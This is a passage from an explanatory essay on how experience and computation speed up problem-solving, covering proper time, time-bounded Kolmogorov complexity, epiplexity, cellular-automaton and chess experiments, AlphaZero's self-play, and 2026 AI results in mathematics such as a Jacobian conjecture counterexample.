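where h is a series of steps that leads to the solution, T(h) is the number of steps, and ν(h) is the probability that the system takes them. For the key, guessing more bits shortens the path and lowers its probability by the same factor, so τ stays at about 2^40.

Proper time is also more informative than average time. If a system solves a problem in 1,000 steps 99% of the time but otherwise runs forever, its average time is infinite, while its proper time is about 1,010. Achille and Soatto prove that a search that divides its time well among many unfinished attempts needs at most about twice the proper time. Letting a model finish each attempt before starting the next can take far longer.

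Suppose that learning from data D raises the probability the system gives to h without changing the length of h. The speed-up is the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Since −log ν(h) is the length of h in the system's own code, the logarithm of the speed-up is the number of bits by which D shortens the encoding of h. Achille and Soatto call this number the information that h and D share, relative to the system. For an ideal compressor, it becomes I(h:D). In the earlier example, experience cuts the description of h from 60 bits to 20, so h and D share 40 bits and the search becomes 2^40 times faster. Hints work the same way, so ten well-chosen bits in a prompt make the search about 1,000 times faster, and a complete plan makes it unnecessary.

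Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the proof is a line of algebra once the definitions are in place. The proof covers only the time saved in finding a solution. A system can save more time by shortening h itself, for example by calling a ready-made tool instead of taking a hundred separate steps.

### The ceiling, and a conflict with Occam's razor

A further result limits how much experience can help. Suppose that the old solutions and the new one come independently from the same source q. The old solutions can then reveal something about the new one only by revealing something about q, so

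I(h:D) ≤ K(q).

The greatest possible speed-up is about 2^K(q), however much data the system collects. If q is a short program that prints random solutions of every kind, the system can learn almost nothing from them, even though each solution may be very complex.

This seems to conflict with Occam's razor, which favors simpler explanations. Machine learning usually favors simple models because a model that stores too many details of its training data may fail on new data. But in Achille and Soatto's theory, a solver gains most from experience when the source of its problems is complex, and it should store as much useful information as it can.

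Achille and Soatto resolve the conflict by distinguishing two tasks. A predictor has to answer before the truth is known, so an irrelevant detail it has memorised can mislead it. A solver with a verifier can check its answer before giving it, so a bad memory wastes some time but doesn't lead to a wrong answer, and a good one saves a search. They add that even an animal in the physical world may do better to remember how fast a feather falls than to work it out from the laws of motion, if the calculation takes too long.

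The conflict is milder than it first appears, because Occam's razor is about choosing an explanation for given data, while the ceiling is about which sources leave the most to learn. A solver still becomes faster by finding shorter descriptions, as in Solomonoff's plan. Even a low ceiling may leave room for a large speedup. If the source had a K of only 500 bits, like Yudkowsky's imagined laws of physics, experience could still speed up a search by a factor of up to 2^500, or about 10^150.

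The ceiling also assumes an ideal compressor, and a real solver can gain more than 2^K(q) from its data. Suppose every problem in a series has the same 1,000-bit solution, which a 50-bit program can generate. An ideal compressor needs only 50 bits to describe the solution from the start, so experience can save it at most 50 bits. A solver that doesn't recognise the pattern starts with 1,000 bits and saves nearly all of them by storing the solution once. Goldberg and colleagues caution more generally that central properties of K can fail for versions with a time limit. One such property is that x contains as much information about y as y does about x. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from their product may take far too long.

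### From a conjecture about text to a scaling law

To predict how the speed-up grows with the amount of training data, Achille and Soatto need an assumption about the source of the data. They start from Hilberg's law, a conjecture that in human language, the information shared by two neighbouring passages of n characters each grows in proportion to n^β, with β between 0 and 1. Estimates from compressed text put β at about 0.8. One kind of source that behaves like this has an endless supply of fixed facts, a few of which come up constantly and most rarely, so more reading keeps turning up facts that will be useful again.

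They extend the law to passages of unequal length and treat training data as the first passage and the solution as the second. For a solution of T tokens (words or parts of words) and n tokens of training data, where n is much larger than T, this gives

log(speed-up) ≈ T^β − βT/n^(1−β),

leaving out constant factors. Long solutions therefore gain most from training, and more data brings the speed-up closer to its limit of 2^(T^β). To stay within a fixed number of bits of that limit, the training data has to grow in proportion to T^(1/(1−β)). The paper works this out as T^1.25 for β = 0.8, so that solutions of 10,000 tokens would need about 100,000 tokens of data. This looks like a slip, since 1/(1 − 0.8) is 5, and the fifth power of 10,000 is 10^20.

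The law is a conjecture even for text, and extending it to solutions is a further assumption. It also can't hold forever if the source has a finite K, because the shared information has to level off at the ceiling. So the formula is much less secure than the theorem linking speed to shared information.

### Solving everything and learning nothing

A solver with a verifier and unlimited time can succeed by brute force, so it doesn't need experience. Achille and Soatto conclude that a system with unlimited computing power, rewarded only for correct answers, can become what they call a savant, which gets a perfect score without learning anything from its data except how to run such a search.

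A time limit makes it easy to calculate how much a system has to learn. Suppose an untrained system needs 2^60 steps to solve a problem. If it has only 2^40 steps, it must learn at least 20 bits that help with that problem. If it has 2^50, 10 bits are enough, and with 2^60 it need not learn any. Achille and Soatto therefore expect that as developers make models larger and give them more time to compute, the models will at first learn more and may then start to learn less, even while their scores stay perfect.

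Achille and Soatto propose subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the proper time. Developers already penalise long reasoning in many models, usually to save money, and on this theory the penalty should also make the models learn more. But the result shows only that a system with unlimited time doesn't have to learn, not that training would produce such a system, and they illustrate the expected decline with a sketched curve rather than measurements. Real models also have far too little time to search everything. Each additional bit in the description of a solution doubles the time needed to find it by blind search, so a thousand times more computing power makes up for only about ten bits of missing knowledge.

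## Whether computation can create something new to learn

A program can use a random 256-bit key to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on until the output is a billion bits long. The machine-learning library JAX generates random numbers in much this way, as Finzi and colleagues note. If the cipher is as strong as cryptographers believe, it works as a pseudorandom generator. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few thousand bits, enough for the key, the cipher and a loop. But someone who has the billion bits without the key can't compress them in practice, and trying every key would take up to 2^256 attempts, about 10^77.

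Limiting the running time doesn't change this. The time-limited version of K, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. The cipher is fast, so with a limit of a trillion steps, K^t of the output is still a few thousand bits. Levin's Kt adds only the logarithm of the running time, which is at most 40 bits here. Both measures account for the time it takes to run a program but not the time it takes to find one, and a person without the key fails because finding the program takes too long.

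A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of k bits to n bits, and every fast test must accept its outputs almost exactly as often as it accepts n coin flips. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of k. "Almost exactly" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other fixed power of 1/k. Equivalently, no fast program can predict the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than by guessing. A bounded learner could study the first 999 million bits of the output and still be right only about half the time about the next one.

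### How hard it is to find a short program

Goldberg and colleagues survey what is known in complexity theory about finding short programs. The basic problem is to decide, given a string x, a length s and a time limit t, whether some program of at most s bits outputs x within t steps. Anyone given such a program can check it by running it, so the problem is in NP. Finding the program by trying every candidate takes up to about 2^s runs.

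If one-way functions exist, no fast method solves this problem. Such a method could estimate K^t at a few thousand for the cipher's output and about a billion for coin flips. It could therefore tell the two apart, which by definition no fast test can do. The argument doesn't depend on a particular cipher, because cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function.

One-way functions also limit learning from examples. They can be used to construct rules that label every input 0 or 1, with each rule picked out by a key. Without the key, no fast program can tell a rule's labels from coin flips. Suppose a fast learner could study labelled examples and then predict the label of a new input with 51% accuracy. On coin-flip labels, it would get 50%, because the old labels reveal nothing about the new one. Measuring its accuracy would therefore tell the rule from coin flips,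 which no fast program can do without the key. So a rule can have a short, fast program and still be unlearnable for every bounded learner.

The converse is also roughly true. If pseudorandom generators don't exist, some fast test can distinguish coin flips from a list of random inputs followed by the labels that an unknown rule gives them. A standard argument turns this test into a program that predicts the next bit of the list slightly better than chance. Because the inputs are random, the bits it predicts must be labels. Goldberg and colleagues see no contradiction between these limits and the success of machine learning in practice. The limits apply to a learner that must handle every rule a small circuit can compute, and nobody has shown that real systems can do that.

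Even the source code of the process that generates the examples may not help answer new questions. For example, a program could choose a random x, print f(x) as a question and print a suitable bit of x as the answer, where f is a one-way function. Anyone with the program can produce as many correctly answered questions as they like, but to answer a new one they have to work back from f(x) to x. A sealed program could have the same problem with its own simulations if it can run them forwards but can't answer questions that require running them backwards.

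A time-limited version of the Solomonoff predictor would be feasible if K^t were easy to estimate, according to a theorem by Goldberg and colleagues. In the theorem, a hidden program of s bits, which may use randomness, prints a sequence of blocks, and the predictor must assign nearly correct probabilities to the next block at most positions. If a fast method could produce, for any string, a number no lower than its K and at most slightly higher than its K^t, then a fast predictor would exist for long enough sequences. The ideal predictor needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) blocks, where ε is the permitted error and δ is the share of positions where it may fail. The bound for the fast predictor grows roughly as s/(ε⁶δ⁵) for blocks of a fixed size. With s at 1,000 and both tolerances at 10%, ignoring constants, the ideal predictor needs about a million blocks and the bound for the fast one is about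 10^14.

The construction uses a measure of depth related to Bennett's logical depth. This measure is the number of bits by which the shortest time-limited description of the data exceeds its Kolmogorov complexity K. A known prediction method takes time exponential in this depth, which can be as large as s for the whole sequence. The construction therefore cuts the sequence into stretches, and the predictor uses all the earlier stretches as a reference while it works on the current one. This spreads the total depth over many stretches, most of which are shallow enough to predict quickly.

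This theorem can't be used if one-way functions exist, because the estimates it requires would break every pseudorandom generator. A bounded learner might still predict many particular sequences well, but it couldn't have a guarantee that covers every sequence that a short, fast program can generate.

### One direction can be harder than the other

A time limit also breaks the symmetry of information, the rule that describing x and then y given x takes about as many bits as describing y and then x given y. Let x be n random bits and let y = f(x), where f is a one-way function that maps each x to a different y of the same length. A short program can compute y from x by applying f. With unlimited time, a short program can also recover x from y, by trying every n-bit string until f maps one to y. K, which has no time limit, is therefore small in both directions.

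Under a time limit, trying every x takes too long. If 20 extra bits were usually enough to get from y to x quickly, f would be easy to invert, because anyone could try all the million or so programs of that length on y and check each result by applying f. The same argument rules out any number of bits that grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. So describing y first must take more bits in total, though the argument doesn't show how many more.

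### The refuted hypothesis and the open problem

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that many hardness results had assumed. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from clauses of three terms can be made true. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

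The title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. A running time of 2^(n/log n) would refute the hypothesis, but for a million variables it still comes to about 2^50,000 steps. Results that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support. The results above still stand because they assume one-way functions, which by definition only have to take longer to invert than any fixed power of the input's length.

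The refutation does affect very simple one-way functions. A circuit of logic gates can be written as a 3-SAT formula with about as many variables as the circuit has gates. If a function of a k-bit key needs only a fixed multiple of k gates, the new algorithm inverts it in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than k, so the function can't be exponentially hard to invert. A function that needs k² gates gives a formula with about k² variables, and the algorithm may well be slower on it than trying all 2^k keys.

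The P versus NP question was still unresolved in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*. If P equals NP, one-way functions don't exist and short, fast programs are easy to find in the theorists' sense, meaning in polynomial time. If P and NP differ, one-way functions may still not exist, because problems that are hard in the worst case could be easy on typical inputs. Goldberg and colleagues say nobody knows whether a fast method of computing K^t would make every NP problem easy.

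### A measure for bounded learners

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that takes the learner's limits into account. A model, in their definition, is a program that gives each possible dataset a probability. It must be able to calculate the probability of any dataset it is shown, and to generate random datasets with those probabilities, each within T steps. The best model P* minimises

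|P| + the average of log(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the model's length in bits, X is the random data, and the second term is the average length of the data when encoded with the model. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data. The second term, calculated for P*, is their time-bounded entropy.

Suppose the data are a million flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. A model that treats both sides as equally likely might take 100 bits, plus a million bits to encode the flips. A model with the right bias might take 150 bits, but it encodes the flips in about 722,000. The second total is smaller, so the epiplexity is about 150 bits and the time-bounded entropy is about 722,000 bits. If the coin were fair, the first model would give the smaller total, and the epiplexity would be about 100 bits. In both cases, nearly all of the information is entropy, and very little is structure.

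The definition also handles pseudorandom generators correctly. A short model could generate their outputs perfectly by choosing a random seed and running the generator. But it must also calculate the probability of any given string, which requires determining whether some seed produces that string. The time limit therefore applies to the search for the seed. K^t requires no such search, because the program can include the seed.

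Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy of a generator's n-bit output is nearly n, although the seed has only k bits, and that the output's epiplexity is nearly constant. The probabilities a model assigns can't add up to more than one, so it can save at least 20 bits on fewer than one in a million of all n-bit strings. Checking whether the model saves that much on a string is therefore a fast test that coin flips almost never pass, and a secure generator's outputs can hardly ever pass it either. Adding up over all possible savings shows that the model saves at most about one bit on average, plus a term that is negligible for a secure generator.

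A deterministic computation can therefore turn 256 bits into a billion bits of information for any bounded learner. This doesn't contradict the non-increase of information, which concerns Kolmogorov complexity. But the learner can't distinguish the new bits from random noise. The theorem shows that computation can create apparent randomness, not that it can create structure.

The proven result about structure is much weaker. If one-way functions exist, some n-bit data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n, which is only about 40 for a trillion bits. The proof doesn't identify such data, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that natural data seem to have far more structure than this bound guarantees.

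The proof also reveals a gap in the definition, which limits how long a model takes to run but not how long it takes to find, a flaw it shares with K^t. The proof uses data that depend on a fixed secret key, and it compares short models with a longer one that contains the key. The longer model runs fast and is still short enough to beat the others, so the definition allows it, even though no bounded learner could find the key by studying the data.

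### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all models, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. This largely closes the gap, because the time spent on training counts towards the limit. Their simpler estimate is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. The loss is the number of bits the network needs to encode each new token before learning from it. If the loss falls in a straight line from five bits a token to three over the first million tokens and then stays there, the area is a million bits. For coin flips the loss never falls, and for a simple repeating pattern it falls almost at once, so both areas are small.

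The simpler estimate is a heuristic. It subtracts the length of a code for the training data given the network from the length of a code for the data and the network together. Each length is an upper bound on the corresponding K, but the difference between the lengths needn't be an upper bound on the difference between the two Ks. The subtraction also relies on the symmetry of information, which can fail under a time limit.

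The more careful estimate trains a second network, the student, on text generated by the first, the teacher. Someone with an exact copy of the student who wants to repeat its training must be told which tokens the teacher produced. An efficient code for those tokens is short whenever the teacher and the student make similar predictions. The encoded tokens describe the trained student, and their total length is the estimate. It is usually a fraction of the simpler estimate and takes two to ten times as long to compute. The two estimates mostly rank datasets in the same order, though Finzi and colleagues don't guarantee this.

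Finzi and colleagues also combine the simpler estimate with published scaling laws, which predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. For a trillion tokens of text, their formula gives about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes) of epiplexity for very large networks, some 3% of the total description. For a trillion tokens of small images, it gives about 5 billion bits. These figures are far above anything proved, depend on the heuristic, and apply only to neural networks. Finzi and colleagues accept that a much simpler program might reproduce natural data by simulating physics, using far more computing than anyone could have.

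### Three cellular automata

The best evidence that computation can create structure comes from experiments with very simple programs. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that all change at once according to a rule. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are eight combinations of three cells, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues compared three of them:

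| Rule | What each cell does at every step |
|---|---|
| 15 | takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state |
| 30 | copies its left neighbour if it and its right neighbour are both off, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state |
| 54 | switches its state if at least one neighbour is on |

For each rule, they started from random rows of 64 cells and ran the rule for 1,000 steps to get past the initial transition. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to predict from the resulting row what the row would be 48 steps later. The transformers had up to nine layers. The estimates were for 100 million tokens of these later rows.

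Under rule 15, the row moves one cell to the right and inverts at each step. After 48 steps the inversions cancel out, and the final row is the starting row moved 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30 the networks made no progress, and they could predict the final rows no better than coin flips. Under rule 54 the loss fell slowly throughout training. Some of the result remained unpredictable, but the networks learned a lot of structure, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

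Measured by K, the three are almost the same. A program of perhaps a few hundred bits can compute each final row from its starting row, and the programs differ only in an eight-bit table. They also take equally long to run. So whether the computation gives a bounded learner nothing, noise or something to learn depends on details of the rule that program length and running time don't capture.

The experiment doesn't quite fit the theory, though. Simulating 48 steps of 64 cells takes 3,072 table lookups. The whole dataset takes about five billion, which an ordinary computer can do within minutes. A short, fast program can therefore predict every final row perfectly under all three rules, so by the formal definition, both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy should be small even under rule 54. The networks did worse because they had to produce the final row without writing down the rows in between.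 The estimates therefore show what these networks could learn under that restriction.

Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues supports this reading. They used rule 54 again, with 64 steps, and let some networks write down every fourth row before the final one. With little computing power, these networks did worse than those that went straight to the final row. The direct networks extracted more and more structure as their computing power grew. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned to simulate the rule, which takes far fewer bits to describe, so a learner with less computing time can have more structure to learn.

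The Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, shows more clearly what a learner without enough time can learn. Some runs contain gliders, small patterns that move one cell diagonally every four steps. A learner who knows this can work out with one division where a glider will be after a billion steps, if nothing gets in its way, while one who knows only the rules has to simulate every step. To predict a crowded grid, a learner would need to recognise many kinds of pattern and know what happens when they collide. This knowledge follows from the rules, but its description is much longer than theirs.

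Noguer i Alonso (2026) points out in *Financial Epiplexity* that a model can learn a great deal from a simulator of market crises if it sees only the simulated prices. If the model also has the simulator's code and enough time to run it whenever it needs an answer, the epiplexity of those prices may collapse. A sealed program has the code of its own simulations, so it can create something to learn only about simulations that are too slow to rerun on demand. It can learn shortcuts for those from earlier runs.

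### The same chess games in two orders

Rearranging data is one of the simplest computations, but it can change what a network learns. Finzi and colleagues took a large collection of chess games from the website Lichess and wrote each game in two orders, one with the moves before the final position and one with the moves after it. A few instructions convert one version into the other, so K is practically the same for both. But getting the position from the moves only requires replaying the game, while getting the moves from the position requires working out how the game might have reached it.

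They trained networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters on up to about 5 billion characters. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict and raised the estimated epiplexity. The difference disappeared for networks with little computing power, which probably learned only surface statistics that both versions share.

Finzi and colleagues then tested whether the extra structure was useful. They took networks with 10 million parameters and trained them further on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The first task was to find the best moves in difficult chess puzzles, and the two versions did about equally well. The second was to sort positions into nine classes according to which side was ahead and by how much, and the network that had seen the position first was clearly more accurate.

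The result fits the paper's explanation that predicting moves from a position forces a network to understand the position better. But each evaluation example began with a position, exactly as in the position-first training data, while the other network had only seen positions at the end of a game. A simpler explanation for part of its lower accuracy may be the unfamiliar format, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

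Epiplexity counts all structure, whether or not it is useful. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good results on any particular task, but they do find a correlation in language models. A method that favours text on which the loss is falling fastest gave higher estimated epiplexity than ordinary sampling, and better results on a set of seven tasks. Noguer i Alonso replaces the general measure with a narrower one for investors. It counts the bits that the data save in describing a chosen target, such as future returns, beyond what a benchmark model saves, and subtracts the bits needed to describe the model. A dataset can therefore contain a lot of structure and still have no value by this measure.

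### Learning more than the source contains

Finzi and colleagues go further and argue that a learner can extract more structure from data than was in the program that generated it. They quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. A model that can predict the murderer's name just before the detective reveals it must have solved the case. The mystery's author didn't have to solve it, and could choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards.

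They tested this with sequences of 512 symbols drawn from an alphabet of eight. For each sequence, a program created a random table of the probabilities of each symbol following any given symbol, then used the table to generate the sequence. A network received the table with some entries hidden, followed by the sequence. It could look up the visible probabilities, but had to estimate the hidden ones by counting how often one symbol had followed another so far. The networks learned to do both, and their final loss matched the theoretical value for using the two methods together. The estimated epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

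The program that generated the sequences only looks up probabilities and never counts anything, so the networks had learned a method that the program doesn't contain. But counting is a simple method, and the experiment shows only a modest gain. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no general limit on how far the data's epiplexity can exceed the length of the program that generates the data, but they haven't proved this.

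Their claim seems to conflict with Achille and Soatto's theorem limiting how much a program can learn from experience. Under the theorem, old solutions from a source q can speed up the search for a new one by a factor of at most about 2^K(q), so there should be little to learn from a source with a short program.

The two results measure information differently. Suppose an automaton's program, including its starting state, is 300 bits long, and a learner has stored a million bits about the automaton's moving patterns and their collisions. With unlimited time, the learner could regenerate the million bits from the program, so their Kolmogorov complexity is hardly more than 300 bits. The ceiling applies to this measure. Epiplexity counts the information a learner has to store when it has no time to regenerate it.

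The ceiling is also very high for most sources. A source of 10,000 bits, little more than a kilobyte, allows a speed-up of up to 2^10,000, or about 10^3010. Suppose a computer can take 2^118 steps, as many as the computer running since the Big Bang, and faces a problem that takes 2^5,000 steps without experience. It would need 4,882 bits of help from its earlier solutions, less than half of what the ceiling allows. The ceiling would rule out only problems that take more than about 2^10,118 steps without experience.

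## What programs have learned from games and mathematics without new observations

AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed in 2017, is the clearest case of a program that learned something valuable by computing alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) describe in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* how it learned the three games (shogi is a Japanese relative of chess). They gave it the rules of each game and a learning algorithm, but no human games or advice about strategy.

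### How AlphaZero taught itself

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the final result, where a win is +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The search explores lines of play from the current position. It favours moves the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has rarely tried. The program then picks its move according to how often the search explored each one.

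At the start, the network's parameters are random and its outputs are worthless. The program plays both sides of a game, and the rules determine the result z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where π is the share of the search that went to each move and the sum runs over the moves. (The full formula also penalises large parameters.) The first term makes v a better forecast of the result. The second makes the network's probabilities more like the search's choices. It is the average length of a code for those choices, so here too learning is a form of compression.

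The search usually picks better moves than the network does alone, because it looks ahead, so the network improves by imitating it. A better network then directs the search to better moves and evaluates the resulting positions more accurately.

A simpler game shows how this can start with an untrained network. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of 300, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Suppose the search looks only one move ahead. At first it finds a win only when one or two stones are left. Once the network has learned those two cases, the search finds that a player facing three stones loses, because either move leaves the opponent with a win. Next it finds that a player facing four or five stones wins, and then that a player facing six loses. After enough rounds, the network correctly predicts that the player facing 300 stones will lose against good play,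 although the search has never looked more than one move ahead.

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games and 16 newer ones to train the network. It trained a separate network for each game:

| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | won 91.2% of games |
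| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% of games |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on knowledge from human experts, and AlphaGo Zero was an earlier DeepMind program. DeepMind's AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. It played about 44 million games over the full nine hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025).

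### Where its knowledge came from

Finzi and colleagues remark that it is surprisingly tricky to say where the information in AlphaZero's network came from. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the network contains hardly any information, because the rules and the algorithm that produced it are short, and the number of training steps, 700,000, takes only 20 bits to write down.

AlphaZero chose some of its moves at random, and thousands of chips working in parallel may not finish their games in the same order every time. The trained network may therefore contain many random bits, which would raise its Kolmogorov complexity. But Silver and colleagues found that independent training runs led to similar performance, so its skill can't depend on which random bits it got.

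The view that running time matters better explains the benefit of training. In principle, the untrained program could play just as well by running the whole training before its first move. But the machine AlphaZero used in its matches had only four chips, compared with the 5,000 that generated its training games. That machine would take about 15 months to generate the chess games, and the match rules allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. The trained network stores the results of that work in a form the program can use immediately.

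This also makes the search more selective. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, yet AlphaZero won a match with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.8 billion ways to play the next six moves. If a network narrows each choice to four moves, only about 4,000 remain.

Those who stress observation can accept all this, because the rules of chess leave nothing about the game to observe. AlphaZero could generate any number of real chess games and determine every result itself. But if DeepMind had left out castling, AlphaZero would have become very good at chess without castling, and no amount of self-play would have revealed the mistake. The rules therefore had to come from outside, and so did the network design and most of the training settings, which DeepMind had developed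 for AlphaGo Zero.

Computing replaced some of the knowledge that people had supplied before. Rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change who is winning, and AlphaGo Zero used this fact to turn each position into eight training examples. AlphaZero did not use it and still beat AlphaGo Zero in a match. AlphaZero also rediscovered common human chess openings without having seen a human game. The resemblance presumably comes from the rules, since AlphaZero had nothing else in common with human players.

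The same learning algorithm works for all three games, but what a network learns from one game does not carry over to the others. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

### The Jacobian counterexample

Mathematics also has complete rules, and in 2026 AI models used them to settle many questions that had been open for decades. One result, short enough to check by hand, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches volume at a given point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, any two different points close enough to it have different outputs. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two different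 points have the same output, however far apart they are.

This map of three variables is a counterexample:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But F sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

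Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the map on 20 July 2026. The announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026). Computer-checked verifications appeared the same day.

Anyone could have written a short program to find such a map. It would go through all maps with whole-number coefficients and all pairs of points with fractional coordinates, in order of length. For each combination, it would compute the determinant and compare the two outputs, and it would print the first counterexample and stop. The program might take a few thousand bits, so the K of that counterexample is no higher than that. The formula above is even shorter. Typed without spaces and outer brackets, and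 with a caret before each power (x^2 for x²), it has 67 characters from a set of 13 symbols, or about 250 bits. Its K was just as low in 1939, before anyone had found it.

The difficulty was the time a search would take. There are about 10^75 strings of 67 characters that use those 13 symbols, far too many to try. Searching through lists of coefficients would take even longer. The map has degree seven, and three polynomials of that degree in three variables have 360 coefficients altogether. Even with only 16 possible values for each coefficient, there would be about 10^433 maps to try.

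Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls the verification extremely quick but thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find the map. The determinant of a map of degree seven can have degree 18, and for it to be constant, 1,329 of its coefficients must all be zero. That is many more conditions than there are coefficients to choose. (Tao's post gives 1,299, apparently a slip, and counts the 120 coefficients of a single polynomial.)

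The map looks much less miraculous with the right concepts. Tao starts with the operation of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. A further condition keeps the linear and quadratic polynomials from sharing a root. A small change then can't turn one of the three inputs into another, which makes the map invertible near any point.

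This version has too many variables, so the last step is to take a three-dimensional slice. Apart from symmetries, there are only three kinds of slice to try, and one of them gives the counterexample. For someone who already knows these concepts, choosing among the three takes less than two bits of information. Mathematicians worked out this explanation after they had the map, so it doesn't show how Claude found the map. The conjecture is still open for two variables, and Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why that slice works.

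### The Navier–Stokes proof and the count of solved problems

Most of the 2026 results are proofs, which can be much longer than the Jacobian map. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it does not, because under a smooth outside force the speed in the equations can become infinite in a finite time. The official problem statement allows such a force, but the proof does not settle what happens without one.

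*AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that the work took 88 hours. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and put the cost in the millions of dollars. If all the agents worked the whole time, that is about 100 years of work for one agent. As with McCabe's billion PCs, running 10,000 copies of an agent adds only a few bits to K.

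The following month, OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results from about 4,000 problems. OpenAI considered 63% of these results full solutions. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems. The average result took three hours of ordinary computing, which they estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000, a cost that many mathematicians could afford. The other problems may need more computing, better methods or concepts that nobody has yet.

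*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in early December by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples like the Jacobian map, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

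K is also a poor guide to how difficult a proof is. On 20 November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Some proof of it has a low K, because a short program could find one by checking all possible proofs in order. But the shortest version of Alpöge and Claude's proof mentioned in Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* is 76,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

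### What the models got from people

These models started with much more than AlphaZero did, because their training data included a large part of the mathematical literature, and their proofs draw on it. The mathematician Roman Sauer describes an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer's favourite trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. Sauer used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert later extended in a second paper. The trick and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considers as different as they could be.

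In the mathematics of 2026, programs worked from the axioms and a library of human work, so their results don't show what a program could derive from the axioms alone. The library shortens the search, as solved problems do in Solomonoff's plan. It is stored data by the time the program starts on a problem, so a sealed program with the same library would have the same advantage.

People also chose the problems and sometimes the approach. Selecting one of 4,000 problems takes only 12 bits, but choosing an approach can help far more. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis towards a simpler problem he already understood, and that Claude then supplied key steps. It is hard to tell how much people contributed to OpenAI's October results, because the company disclosed its prompts for only ten of them.

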